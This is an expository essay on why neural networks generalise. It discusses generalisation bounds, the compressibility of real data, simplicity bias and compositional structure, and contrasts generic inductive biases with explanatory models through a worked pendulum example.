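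### What a bound leaves unexplained

A compression bound guarantees low test error for a solution that fits the training data well and has a short description, but it doesn't explain why training finds such a solution. If gradient descent had instead found a rule that memorises the data, the theorem would still have been true and would have given a bound of 0.59. The blog post *Do we know why deep learning generalizes yet?* argues that a bound therefore differs from a scientific theory, because it makes no prediction that an experiment could contradict.

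Wilson argues that simple solutions occupy so much of parameter space that an optimiser would have to be "actively adversarial" to miss them. This explanation comes from the geometry of the network, not from the bound, and it is incomplete. In an experiment by Das and colleagues, the scale of the initial weights had a large effect on the test accuracy of SGD networks that fitted their training images almost perfectly, although nothing in the procedure was adversarial. Wilson also says it is an open question why larger networks are more strongly biased towards compressible solutions.

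A further difficulty affects guarantees based on uniform convergence, which promise that training and test error are close for every rule in some set. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed examples in 2019 where such guarantees fail even if the set contains only the rules that gradient descent would actually find. A simplified version shows how. Each input has one useful coordinate, equal to 0.1 times its label of $+1$ or $-1$. It also has a million random coordinates with a total squared length of about 2. One step of gradient descent from zero on 100 examples gives weights proportional to the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its label. The resulting score, counted as positive when the answer is correct, has two parts:

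- The useful coordinate contributes $100 \times 0.1^2 = 1$ for every input.
- The random coordinates contribute about 2 for a training example, because the weights contain that example's own pattern, and about 0 for a new input.

Training examples therefore score about 3 and new inputs about 1, so the rule makes almost no errors on either. Reversing the sign of every random coordinate in the training set gives a second data set that was just as likely to occur, but the same rule scores $1 - 2 = -1$ on every example in it and gets them all wrong. Any bound on the gap between training error and error on new inputs that holds for nearly every data set must therefore allow a gap of almost 100%, even though the rule generalises almost perfectly.

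The example does not rule out every kind of bound. The countable-hypothesis bound only limits how far test error can rise above training error, and here test error is below training error. Deleting the million random weights would also leave a very short rule that predicts just as well, and the compression bound applies to that rule. For linear regression, *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* also avoids the problem by considering only small-norm rules that fit the given data set perfectly. The old rule fits none of the reversed examples, so a restriction of this kind excludes it.

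A valid generalisation bound can still be a poor guide to which network will generalise better. The same blog post cites tests by Jiang and colleagues in which many proposed complexity measures were negatively correlated with the generalisation gap, so networks that scored as less complex tended to generalise worse.

Gastpar and colleagues proved in 2023 that, in the overparameterised setting, no bound computed only from the training data and the learned rule can be close to the true error for every algorithm and every source of data. The oatmeal table from the no-free-lunch argument shows why on a small scale. "Copy the first digit" fits all six known bowls, but its error on the other two is 0 under one completion of the table and 1 under another. The data and the rule are the same in both cases, so no number calculated from them can be close to both errors. A reliably tight estimate has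 to assume something about where the data come from.

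## What the data must be like for a generic preference to succeed

A preference for some functions over others improves a network's predictions only if the true function is among the preferred ones. This condition can be stated exactly for linearised networks, which generalise well when the target consists mostly of patterns to which the network's kernel gives large eigenvalues. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* points out that this analysis measures how well a bias matches a target, but doesn't explain why the same bias so often matches real data. Photographs, product reviews and records of airline delays have little in common on the surface, yet similar networks can learn to predict all of them.

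### Measuring how compressible real data are

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real datasets have low Kolmogorov complexity and that neural networks favour low complexity. To get an upper bound on the complexity of two datasets, they compressed them with bzip2, an ordinary file compressor, and added the size of the decompression program. They then did the same with randomly shuffled copies.

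| Dataset | Compressed size | Compressed size after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Review Full (text) | 393.2 MB | 836.7 MB |
| LibriSpeech (recorded speech) | 8.36 GB | 9.69 GB |

Random data almost never compress. Of all strings of a given length, at most a fraction $2^{1-k}$ have a description that is $k$ or more bits shorter than the string itself, so the chance of shortening a random string by even one kilobyte is below 1 in $10^{2400}$. Goldblum and colleagues put the probability of compressing the Amazon reviews this well by chance at less than $10^{-1292913987}$. The saving does not come only from a wasteful file format, because shuffled copies of the data compress less well. The difference between the originals and the shuffled copies is large for text and only about 14% for speech, though bzip2 is not designed for sound.

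Compressible inputs are not enough for supervised learning, which also needs a simple relation between inputs and labels. Goldblum and colleagues measured this with trained networks. If a network gives the correct label a probability of $p$, a standard code can store that label in about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. For $n$ examples with inputs $X$ and labels $Y$, this leads to

$$\frac{K(Y\mid X)}{n} \;\le\; \frac{\text{CE}}{\ln 2} + \frac{K(p) + 2\log_2 K(p) + c}{n},$$

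where CE is the network's average cross-entropy loss, $K(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the network, and $c$ is a small constant. Storing the 50,000 training labels of CIFAR-10 directly takes about 166,000 bits. A network with an average loss of 1 bit per label would reduce this to 50,000, and the saving would have to pay for the description of the network. To keep that description short, Goldblum and colleagues trained networks that could vary in only 250 to 5,000 directions and rounded the resulting values. The program itself took about 2.5 kilobytes, or 20,000 bits. Even with these costs included, the networks compressed the labels of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and most of the tabular datasets they tried.

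They also proved a converse. If the labels are random and there are enough examples, with high probability no classifier of limited size can fit even the *training* labels appreciably better than guessing. The networks in the random-label experiment could fit their labels because they had dozens of parameters for each image.

### What becomes of the uniform average

The no-free-lunch theorem gives equal weight to every possible labelling. Goldblum and colleagues illustrate how strange this assumption is with a sequence of one million 1s, which under equal weighting is as likely to be followed by a 0 as by another 1. They conclude that the theorem has no direct relevance to building models for real data.

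Wolpert had asked for evidence that the world departs from uniformity in the direction that the algorithm favours, because non-uniformity alone is not enough. The label experiment partly meets this demand, because it used neural networks to do the compressing. But it covers few datasets, and people tend to publish datasets in which they expect something to be predictable. Goldblum and colleagues accept that nobody can prove such a claim about all real-world data.

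They also question the lesson people often draw from the theorem, that an expert must choose a specialised method for each problem. Suppose a program picks the best of 100 million models by their accuracy on 20,000 held-out examples. With probability above 99%, the chosen model's error on new cases exceeds its held-out error by less than 3.4 percentage points. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of models, so automatic selection can be reliable.

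A single flexible model can sometimes replace choosing a different model for each dataset. GoogLeNet, a small image network, reached 93.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 69.8% on the much larger ImageNet. A larger vision transformer reached 72.0% on CIFAR-10 and 81.1% on ImageNet. Goldblum and colleagues added the two networks' outputs together, with a penalty on the weight of the larger one. The combination reached 93.9% on CIFAR-10 and matched the transformer's 81.1% on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, however, it reached only 72.0%, below GoogLeNet's 75.2%.

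### Vision networks on tables

A harsher test of a generic preference is to give a network data it was not designed for. Goldblum and colleagues turned rows of tabular data, such as records for predicting clicks or airline delays, into small greyscale images with one feature per pixel, then trained a convolutional network on the images. Convolution assumes that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Neither is true of these images, because the order of the table's columns is arbitrary.

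The networks still predicted well, and compression bounds accounted for most of their performance. Goldblum and colleagues infer that a preference for low complexity almost entirely explains the result. The experiment shows that these tables have simple solutions that a vision network can find. It is weaker evidence that the network prefers them, because the method for computing the bounds let training vary only a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, which forces the solution to be fairly simple. Predicting much better than chance is also a lower standard than matching a method designed for tables.

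### Language models and simple sequences

Goldblum and colleagues measured language models' preference for simplicity using sequences of known complexity. They built the sequences from small formulas containing the number 2, the position $i$ in the sequence, addition, multiplication and integer division. For example, $(2+i)\times i$ starts with 0, 3, 8, 15. A sequence's complexity was the length of the shortest code for a formula that produces it. They then calculated the probability that versions of GPT-3 assigned to each sequence, always using 30 digits to make the comparison fair. The probability fell roughly exponentially as complexity increased, much as in Solomonoff's ideal learner. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, gave simple sequences a higher probability than the small versions did.

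GPT-3's preference could have come from the vast amount of text it was trained on, so Goldblum and colleagues also tested GPT-2 models with random parameters. They generated a million sequences of ten binary digits, each from a new random model, and defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it by repetition. Sequences such as 0000000000 and 0101010101 appeared far more often than patternless ones.

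A test with sequences of 100 digits shows how much training adds:

| Source of the sequences | Average complexity |
|---|---|
| Coin flips | 98.36 |
| Untrained GPT-2, smallest version | 98.00 |
| Trained GPT-2, smallest version | 60.81 |
| Trained GPT-2, largest version | 46.34 |

The untrained model's sequences are on average only 0.4% less complex than coin flips, although with 100,000 sequences from each source the difference is statistically certain. If just one sequence in 270 were a single repeated digit, that would account for the whole difference, whereas coin flips would practically never produce such a sequence. So the untrained model's preference can be extremely strong for the simplest sequences and still have little effect on typical ones. Most of the simplicity in a trained model's output comes from its training text.

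### The argument from physics

Compression shows that real data have structure but not where it comes from. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, trace it to the laws of physics. They note that there are $256^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible greyscale images with a million pixels, and that specifying an arbitrary classifier would require a separate probability for each. A network with a few million parameters can represent only a tiny fraction of these classifiers.

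Lin and colleagues look at how a class generates data. For a class $y$ and an input $x$, they define $H_y(x) = -\ln p(x \mid y)$, which physicists call a Hamiltonian. If a network can calculate $H_y(x)$ for every class, then by Bayes' rule one more standard layer turns the results into class probabilities. The difficulty of the task therefore depends on how simple $H_y$ is. In physics, it is usually a polynomial of degree 2 to 4, in which only nearby quantities interact and the same rule applies at every place and time. Lin and colleagues use the example of a microphone that records $n$ successive air pressures to show how much these properties simplify the calculation.

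| Assumptions about the Hamiltonian | Parameters | With 1,000 readings |
|---|---|---|
| Degree 2 | $(n+1)(n+2)/2$ | 501,501 |
| Degree 2, only neighbouring readings interact | $2n$ | 2,000 |
| The same, with one rule for all times | 3 | 3 |

Networks can calculate such polynomials cheaply. For a smooth non-linear function $\sigma$ and small $u$ and $v$,

$$\sigma(u+v)+\sigma(-u-v)-\sigma(u-v)-\sigma(-u+v) \;\approx\; 4\,\sigma''(0)\,uv,$$

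so four hidden units are enough to multiply two numbers, provided that $\sigma''(0)$ is not zero. Multiplying 16 numbers in pairs, then multiplying the results in pairs and so on, takes 15 multiplications and about 60 units. Lin and colleagues prove that a single hidden layer would need at least $2^{16}$, or 65,536.

Many physical processes also generate data in stages. A few cosmological parameters determine how matter clumped in the early universe, which determines the pattern of background radiation, which determines the roughly $10^{12}$ numbers a satellite records. A network can recover the parameters by undoing one stage at a time, and each stage is much simpler than the whole process.

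This argument fits physics better than language. In "the keys that she left on the kitchen table are hers", the form of "are" depends on a word eight places earlier, and the gap between them could be much longer. The relation between letters and meanings is mostly conventional, so it is hard to see why it should be a low-degree polynomial. Lin and colleagues concede that drawings, text and music may have more complex Hamiltonians than simple physical systems, but reply that these human products should still resemble the natural data that inspired them much more than they resemble random functions. That is plausible but very weak, since almost anything of interest is unlike a random function. They also warn that a simple Hamiltonian can become complicated if some variables are not recorded, as is normal outside a laboratory.

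### Regularities in photographs

For images, measurements support part of the physical argument. Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, review work from the 1990s in which Daniel Ruderman and William Bialek photographed trees, rocks and a stream in a New Jersey park. The strength of the variation at spatial frequency $k$ followed

$$S(k) = \frac{A}{k^{2-\eta}}, \qquad \eta = 0.19,$$

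so doubling the frequency reduced it by a factor of about 3.5. Pixels with independent random values would show the same strength at every frequency. The photographs also looked statistically alike at different scales. Averaging over blocks of up to 32 by 32 pixels left the distribution of contrast unchanged, after rescaling. Even turning every pixel black or white only moved $\eta$ to 0.20.

Ruderman reproduced this pattern with a model in which paper shapes of many sizes, each a single shade of grey, fall at random and partly cover each other. Brightness hardly changes within an object but jumps at its edge, and objects come in every size.

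Batterman and Woodward conjecture that networks generalise on images because gradient descent selects smooth functions and images are smooth too. This combines two kinds of smoothness. A photograph is smooth when brightness changes slowly from one *pixel* to the next, whereas a classifier is smooth when its output changes slowly from one *image* to another. Smooth photographs do not guarantee a smooth classifier, since the labels could depend on some tiny detail. The conjecture also relies on the facts that people usually label images by large, redundant features, such as the shape of a dog, and that few images lie halfway between a dog and a cat.

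### Functions made of smaller functions

Undoing a process stage by stage amounts to computing a function of functions. *Why and When Can Deep – but Not Shallow – Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality* (Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues, 2016) works out how much smaller a network can be when its target has this form. The curse of dimensionality is the exponential growth in the resources a problem requires as the number of inputs grows. The paper's main example is a tree-shaped function of eight inputs. Four functions each combine a pair of neighbouring inputs, two more each combine a pair of the results, and a final function combines the last two values.

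Let $d$ be the number of inputs, $\varepsilon$ the largest permitted error and $m$ the smoothness of the function, meaning the number of times one can differentiate it and still get continuous, bounded results. Apart from constant factors, the number of units needed is

$$\text{one hidden layer: } \varepsilon^{-d/m}, \qquad \text{deep network matching the tree: } (d-1)\,\varepsilon^{-2/m}.$$

With $d = 8$, $m = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, these come to 100 million and 700. If a function changes no faster than its inputs, describing it to within 0.1 on a grid takes about ten points along each input, or $10^8$ points for eight inputs. The tree consists of seven two-input functions, each of which needs only $10^2$ points. With 16 inputs, the numbers would be $10^{16}$ and 1,500.

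A shallow network needs the 100 million units to approximate *every* smooth function of eight inputs. A particular tree-shaped function might need far fewer, so Poggio and colleagues rely on separate examples to show that the gap between deep and shallow networks is real. They also find that the saving comes from each unit taking only a few inputs, not from using the same weights everywhere, as convolutional networks do. The deep network's connections do not have to match the target's tree exactly, as long as they include it.

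All this concerns which functions a network of a given size can represent. It does not show that training would find the right parameters, or how many examples training would need. Poggio and colleagues also say it is unclear why practical problems should be compositional.

Poggio later argued that all efficiently computable functions are compositionally sparse, meaning that they are composed of functions with few inputs each. *On efficiently computable functions, deep networks and sparse compositionality* (2025) takes up this idea. The basic reason is that a fast computation can run on a circuit of moderate size, and each gate in a circuit has only a few inputs. This explains why compositional structure is so common, but the condition is too broad to explain learning. It also covers encryption, whose designers try to leave no pattern that anyone could learn from examples.

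### Learning a hierarchy from examples

In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023), Cagnetti and colleagues introduced the random hierarchy model, which addresses learning as well as representation. It generates data by rules similar to those of a grammar. A class label produces a group of $s$ high-level features. Each of these produces a group of $s$ features at the next level down, and so on through $L$ levels, which gives $d = s^L$ input features. Each label or feature can produce any of $m$ equivalent groups, called synonyms. The rules are chosen at random but stay fixed for the whole task, and the network sees only the lowest level and the label.

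With $s = 2$ and $L = 3$, producing an input with eight features takes seven choices. If there are eight classes, eight possible features at each level and eight synonyms for each, then each class has $8^7$ inputs, or about 2.1 million. A network that treated every input as a separate case would need a large share of the 16.8 million in total. Cagnetti and colleagues found that deep convolutional networks need only about

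$$P^* \approx n_c\, m^L$$

training examples, where $n_c$ is the number of classes. In this case that is $8 \times 8^3 = 4{,}096$. Since $m^L = d^{\,\ln m/\ln s}$, the requirement grows as a power of the number of inputs and not exponentially.

The formula comes from comparing real differences between classes with chance variation. Let $v$ be the number of possible features at each level. At any position in the input there are $vm$ possible lowest-level groups, so in $P$ examples each group appears about $P/(n_c v m)$ times with each class. By chance, these counts vary by a relative amount of about $\sqrt{n_c v m/P}$. Some groups are in fact more common in some classes than in others, but every level of random rules shrinks these differences, leaving a relative size of only about $\sqrt{v/m^{L-1}}$. They exceed the chance variation when $P$ is larger than $n_c m^L$.

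Once these differences are detectable, a network can recognise synonyms because they all have the same statistical relation to the class. It can then represent them by one feature, which removes a level from the problem. Cagnetti and colleagues trained networks on tasks with different numbers of classes, synonyms and levels. The number of examples needed followed the formula, and at about that number, replacing one synonym with another stopped changing the networks' internal representations. For networks with a single hidden layer, the number of examples needed still grew exponentially.

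*Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), a thesis that includes this work, calls the model a toy model and says only that hierarchical composition is "arguably" a key property for learning real data. Still, the model includes a condition that the theorems about representation lack, which is that each part of an input has to be informative about the label on its own, before the network has learned the rest of the rule.

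### Functions without partial clues

Parity violates this condition completely, which helps explain why the small networks in the earlier experiments did so badly on it. Parity is hierarchical, since at every level a 0 can come from 00 or 11, and a 1 from 01 or 10. A tree of seven two-input functions computes it for eight inputs, and the formula for the random hierarchy model would suggest that 16 examples are enough. But under these rules, you can't infer anything about the answer from only some of the digits. Whatever the first two digits are, exactly half of all completions have an odd number of 1s, and the same is true for the first seven. A network therefore cannot discover that 00 and 11 are synonyms by comparing how often each one appears with each label.

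Batterman and Woodward describe similar evidence from image networks. Refinetti and colleagues propose that networks trained by SGD first use the average input of each class, then the correlations between pairs of inputs, and only later relations among three or more. They tested this with artificial CIFAR images that matched the real ones in averages and pairwise correlations but differed in higher-order relations. Batterman and Woodward consider the results supportive but preliminary. For handwritten digits, they show that relations among three pixels separate sevens from fours much better than relations between two. A network that starts with the simple statistics of such images already has useful information to build on, whereas in parity all the information is in the highest-order relation.

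A model can also be unable to implement a short program because the program takes too long to run. Goldblum and colleagues note that a transformer performs a limited amount of computation for each input, so it cannot implement many simple algorithms that would generalise well. They cite studies in which transformers failed on problems with recursive structure.

### Rapid changes and unsuitable encodings

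Spectral bias makes networks slow to learn targets that change rapidly. Suppose a network must classify whole numbers between 0 and 99 as even or odd, and receives each number as a single input scaled to between 0 and 1. If 36 and 38 are in the training set and 37 is not, a smooth function that fits both neighbours will classify 37 as even, so the preference for slow variation is worse here than no preference.

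If the network receives the same number as binary digits, the task becomes trivial, because the answer depends only on the last digit. The problem and its shortest verbal description have not changed. Whether a generic preference suits a problem therefore depends partly on how people present the inputs, and choosing that presentation is one way knowledge of the problem enters a supposedly general-purpose method.

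### Tables, and tasks that need more complex functions

Tabular data are the standard practical example of a poor match. A row might contain a person's age, income and postcode, so neighbouring columns have no natural relation. The correct answer may also change abruptly at a threshold such as a legal age limit. Batterman and Woodward cite evidence that deep networks do less well on such data and take this as support for their view that smoothness matters. Goldblum and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Grinsztajn and colleagues on why methods based on decision trees still outperformed deep learning on tabular data. A decision tree splits the data at thresholds, one feature at a time, so it handles abrupt changes easily.

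This is consistent with the success of vision networks on tables, because a general preference for simple functions can bring a network well above chance even when a more suitable preference does better. Training can also change a network's preference. Goldblum and colleagues mention a transformer that achieved state-of-the-art results on small tables after training on many other small problems, which in effect taught it a new bias.

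Whether a stronger preference for simplicity helps depends on the kind of task. Zhang and colleagues measure simplicity by the degree of a polynomial along lines between data points. Adding a penalty on high degrees to the training loss improved generalisation in image classification, text classification and reinforcement learning. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) reports that Teney and colleagues had also found a benefit from a stronger simplicity preference on images, but argues that the preference's role needs separate study for different types of image task.

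In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney and colleagues looked for tasks where networks generalise better without a preference for simple solutions. They used an automatic search to choose the non-linear function inside a network's units for each task, in place of the usual ReLU. For image classification, the search found functions very similar to the ReLU. It found functions that made the network favour more complex solutions and generalise better for tabular data, some regression problems, some algorithmic tasks such as modular arithmetic, and some datasets with misleading shortcuts.

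## How an inductive bias differs from an explanatory model

A preference for simple or slowly varying functions is not specific to any subject, so it can help with data as different as photographs, product reviews and flight delays. Scientists often use an explanatory model instead. They describe how the data arise and estimate a few meaningful unknown quantities from measurements. The model's parts stand for parts of the process that produced the data, so anyone can state each assumption and change it. A pendulum is simple enough to try both approaches by hand.

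### Two ways to predict a pendulum's period

A pendulum of length $L$ that swings through small angles takes

$$T = 2\pi\sqrt{L/g}$$

for one swing back and forth, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.81 metres per second squared on Earth. The formula follows from Newton's laws for a small weight on a light, rigid rod without friction. If $g$ is unknown, one measurement is enough to estimate it. A 1-metre pendulum takes 2.006 seconds, so $g = 4\pi^2L/T^2 = 9.81$.

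Someone who knows no mechanics could instead measure the periods at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, which are 1.419, 2.006 and 2.457 seconds, and look for a curve through them. Countless polynomials fit these three points. A preference for the lowest degree picks out one of them:

$$T \approx 0.694 + 1.585L - 0.273L^2.$$

| Pendulum | True period | Formula | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 m | 1.737 s | 1.737 s | 1.729 s |
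| 4 m | 4.01 s | 4.01 s | 2.66 s |
| 7 m | 5.31 s | 5.31 s | −1.61 s |
| 1 m, on the Moon | 4.94 s | 4.94 s | 2.01 s |
| 1 m, swinging out to 60° | 2.15 s | 2.01 s | 2.01 s |

At 0.75 metres the quadratic is wrong by only about 0.5%, but it peaks at 2.9 metres and predicts negative periods beyond 6.2 metres. More measurements between 0.5 and 1.5 metres would improve the fit in that range without making the curve reliable at 4 metres.

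For the Moon, the formula needs only a new value of $g$, 1.62. The quadratic has no coefficient that represents gravity. All three of its coefficients would have to grow by a factor of 2.46, which we could learn only from the formula or from new measurements on the Moon.

The assumptions also differ in how one can check them. One can test the formula's assumptions by weighing the rod, measuring the angle of the swing or looking for friction. The quadratic's assumption is about the shape of the answer, that the period follows a gentle curve, and one can test that only by measuring more periods.

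### When the assumptions are false

The formula fails in the last row of the table because 60° is not a small angle, and the true period is 7% longer than the formula gives. Someone who overlooks this and estimates $g$ from such wide swings gets 8.5 instead of 9.81. With this value, the formula predicts 60° swings correctly at every length, so testing it on more of them would not expose the mistake. But $g$ is also the acceleration of a falling object. A dropped stone accelerates at 9.81, and the disagreement shows that some assumption is false.

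A quadratic fitted to three 60° swings is still accurate to within about 0.5% at 0.75 metres. It contains no assumption about angles that could be violated, so its coefficients wouldn't look wrong.

### Breiman's two cultures

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, accused statisticians of trusting their models too easily and divided the profession into two cultures. The data modelling culture assumes that a particular random process produced the data, estimates its parameters and draws conclusions from them. The algorithmic modelling culture treats the process as unknown and judges a method, such as a neural network or a large collection of decision trees, by its accuracy on new cases. He put 98% of statisticians in the first culture and pointed out that their conclusions are about the model's mechanism, which may be a poor imitation of nature's.

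Leo Breiman used the term "Rashomon effect" for cases where many different models fit the data about equally well, after a film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same events. For example, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five predictors out of thirty, and usually many of the resulting equations have errors within 1% of the lowest, although they differ in which variables they show as important. When Breiman trained a small neural network 100 times from different starting points, he found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

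Breiman used this effect to criticise statisticians who present one equation as the truth, but it is also a problem for his own advice. He recommended finding the most accurate predictor first and then extracting information about nature from it. If many equally accurate predictors give different pictures of nature, we cannot use accuracy to choose between them. Averaging over many models, which he suggested as a possible fix, makes predictions more stable but doesn't show which picture is right.

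In a reply published with Breiman's article, the statistician David Cox accepted that a black box can be the better choice when conditions stay much as they were in the data, as in short-term economic forecasting or real-time flood forecasting. But he noted that many predictions concern quite different conditions, such as how cancer rates in the United States would change if doctors used X-rays 10% less. Breiman agreed that such questions call for subject knowledge as well as data. He also accepted data models where the mechanism is understood well enough to determine everything except the parameters. But he thought that starting from a formal model was untenable in many of the most interesting problems of the time. His general answer to changed conditions was to collect data under the new ones, which for the pendulum would mean repeating the three measurements on the Moon.

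Another respondent, Brad Efron, argued that the success of flexible algorithms had to depend on some form of biased estimation, even where nobody had yet identified it. Researchers studying implicit bias later took up this point.

### A false model can predict better

Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, treats explanatory power and predictive accuracy as two separate dimensions, so a model can have much of one and little of the other. Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy was useful for navigation long after astronomers had rejected it. Her definition of explanatory modelling is narrower than the one used here, since it covers only the use of statistical models to test causal hypotheses.

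The two goals can favour different models even when the true one is known. Suppose a student times a 1-metre pendulum five times with tiny swings and five times with swings of 20°, using a stopwatch that is typically off by 0.1 seconds. The true period is 0.015 seconds longer at 20°. A model that includes this difference estimates a separate average for each angle, with a typical error of $0.1/\sqrt5 = 0.045$ seconds. A model that leaves out the angle averages all ten timings, which introduces a systematic error of 0.008 seconds but reduces the random error to 0.032, for a total of about 0.033. The false model predicts better until the student has about 85 timings at each angle.

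Shmueli shows that leaving a real influence out of a linear regression improves predictions when the data are noisy, the effect is small, the predictors are strongly correlated or the sample is small. When only one influence is omitted, her condition is that its true coefficient is smaller than the standard error of its estimate. A better test score is therefore not evidence of a truer model. Test scores can still help someone looking for an explanation, because a theory that predicts much worse than the best black box has probably missed something.

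The number of parameters does not cleanly separate the two approaches either. *Fitting Elephants* (2021) points out that using more parameters than data points goes against the preference in physics for sparse theories. But the work on double descent showed that a large network may compute a simple function. Shmueli also suggests that what counts as too complicated depends on whether the aim is to explain or to predict.

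### Computation and data in place of explicit knowledge

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) uses the history of artificial intelligence to argue against building human knowledge into systems. Researchers worked hard to program expert knowledge of chess, Go and speech into their systems, but general methods that could use more computation, mainly search and learning, eventually outperformed them in each case. He concludes that researchers should build in only the methods for discovering structure, and leave out their own ideas about space, objects or symmetries.

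The chess example supports a weaker conclusion. The program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 searched enormous numbers of positions, which required the exact rules of chess, a complete and correct model of what each move does. The program could do without human ideas about strategy, but it still needed that model. Speech recognition is better evidence for Sutton, because nobody had an exact model of speech to give the program. Sutton also wants systems to discover structure themselves, as people do, and what they discover could include explanatory models.

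Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) argue in *Direct-fit to nature* that neither brains nor artificial networks need an explicit model for much of what they do. They distinguish interpolation, or prediction within the range of past examples, from extrapolation beyond it. To show the difference, they trained a network with about 180,600 weights on 10,000 noisy points from a sine wave, with inputs between −5 and 5. It predicted new points in this range as well as the true function did, but failed outside it, between −15 and −5 and between 5 and 15. A second network, trained to continue waves with frequencies between 2.5 and 4.5 cycles per second, succeeded at the unseen frequencies of 3 and 4 but failed at 1, 2, 5 and 6.

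Hasson and colleagues' solution is to extend the range of the examples. They replaced the target outside the original range with an arbitrary curve from a random walk and trained the first network on 30,000 points from the whole range. It then predicted new points throughout that range, whereas the sine formula would have failed outside the middle section. They think most of real life resembles this second target more than the first. No short formula describes all human faces, but a network trained on 200 million pictures of 8 million people can recognise people it has never seen. Hasson and colleagues expect that the same network would do poorly on East Asian faces if its training pictures included only Western ones.

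Dense sampling also works for the pendulum, as long as few things vary. With ten values each for length, gravity and angle, there are 1,000 combinations to measure. Adding ten values each for air density and the weight of the rod makes it 100,000. A network needs fewer measurements if it suits the structure of the target, but someone has to know which conditions to vary. Hasson and colleagues list dense and wide sampling as only one of five requirements, along with a structured world, a high-dimensional internal code, a suitable objective and effective regularisation. They also concede that people can discover laws of nature and extrapolate to qualitatively new situations, and that direct fitting alone does not explain this ability.

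### Predicting the effect of a change

Some questions cannot be settled by collecting more data from the same source. Suppose a workshop makes pendulums 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres long and always gives them weights of 1, 2 and 3 kilograms respectively. A rule that predicts the period from the weight alone is then correct for every pendulum in the workshop. If someone moves the 3-kilogram weight to the shortest rod, the rule predicts 2.46 seconds, but the period is still 1.42 seconds. The pendulum formula gives the right answer because it does not include weight. A million more records from the workshop would not correct the rule, because each weight would always be paired with the same length.

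Moving the weight is an intervention, a change that someone makes to a system from outside. Cox's X-ray question is also about an intervention. Answering such questions generally requires an experiment or an assumption about what causes what, not just records of which quantities occur together. The computer scientist Judea Pearl bases his theory of causation on this point. He distinguishes three kinds of question: what one observes, what would happen after an intervention, and what would have happened if things had been different. On this view, a model explains a system only if it can be used to answer the second and third kinds. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) argues that the causal view also bears on the ordinary machine learning problem of generalising beyond the training distribution.

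A defender of direct fitting could fix the rule by broadening the workshop's records to include pendulums with exchanged weights, but this works only by adding the results of interventions to the training data. Calling a model explanatory doesn't guarantee correct answers about interventions either. Shmueli observes that social scientists mostly test causal theories by fitting regressions to observational data, where the causal direction comes from the theory rather than the regression.

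### Where the two overlap

Many methods combine a general preference with some knowledge of how the data arise. For example, Breiman worked on detecting chlorine in chemical compounds from their mass spectra, which record the weights of a molecule's fragments. He looked up the typical signs of chlorine and turned them into 1,500 yes-or-no questions for a decision tree, which reached 95% accuracy.

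Convolution is a similar mixture. Researchers can state, test and remove its assumption that position in the picture doesn't matter, as they can with part of an explanatory model. But convolution doesn't describe any object, and the thousands or millions of weights learned in training have no agreed meaning. Sutton accepts convolution and some invariances in modern vision systems, although he advises against building in symmetries. Symmetries can also express knowledge of a pendulum. A network could treat left and right alike, so that it learns about both sides from a swing to either one. This assumption would be false if there were a magnet on one side.

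Even a very general preference can sometimes lead to a rule that extrapolates perfectly. The three measured periods lie on a straight line when plotted against length on logarithmic scales. Someone who prefers power laws, $T = cL^p$, would find $p = 0.5$ and $c = 2.006$, and would correctly predict 4.01 seconds at 4 metres without knowing any mechanics. Successful extrapolation alone therefore doesn't show that a model is explanatory. Like the quadratic, this rule fails on the Moon, because $c$ combines gravity with a mathematical constant and the rule doesn't separate them.

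Physics-informed neural networks include an equation in the training loss. For a pendulum, the network takes a time $t$ and outputs an angle $\theta(t)$, and training minimises

$$\sum_i\big(\theta(t_i)-\theta_i\big)^2 \;+\; \mu\times\text{average over }t\text{ of }\Big(\ddot\theta(t)+\frac{g}{L}\sin\theta(t)\Big)^2.$$

The first term measures the misfit to the observed angles $\theta_i$. The second is a penalty that is zero only if the motion obeys Newton's law, where $\ddot\theta$ is the angular acceleration. The constant $\mu$ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the misfit. Training can estimate $g$ together with the weights, and a user can later change $g$ to its value on the Moon and train again. The penalty is a soft inductive bias, but it is also an explicit statement about the physical process. If the real pendulum has friction, the two terms cannot both reach zero, which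 shows that the equation is incomplete.

Other assumptions are more specific than a general preference for simplicity but less specific than a full equation. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) looks for the weakest assumptions that lead a transformer towards physical laws. One of them is temporal locality, the assumption that the next position depends only on the last few positions. This is true of pendulums as well as planets, and it contains no information about the force.

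### Three grades of structure

Whether a person built an explanatory model into a network is a separate question from whether the network learned one during training. Suppose a network learns to predict the next frame in videos of frictionless pendulums on Earth, with lengths between 0.5 and 1.5 metres. It could capture three grades of structure.

| Grade | What the network might use | Evidence that would support it |
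|---|---|---|
| Features that predict | The frame from one full period earlier, which it copies | Low error on new videos from the same source |
| Latent state | The current angle and angular speed | Correct predictions after someone stops the pendulum and releases it elsewhere; matching changes in output when researchers alter the internal values |
| Law or mechanism | The equation $\ddot\theta = -(g/L)\sin\theta$ | Correct predictions for new lengths or a new $g$, after little or no further training |

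Low test error supports only the first grade, because a network that copies old frames also predicts undisturbed swings perfectly. The copying network fails when someone stops the pendulum and releases it from a different angle, since the earlier frames no longer match what comes next. A network that uses the latent state can continue from the new angle and speed. It should also make the same predictions for two videos of the same pendulum if the current angle and speed are the same, even if the earlier motion was different.

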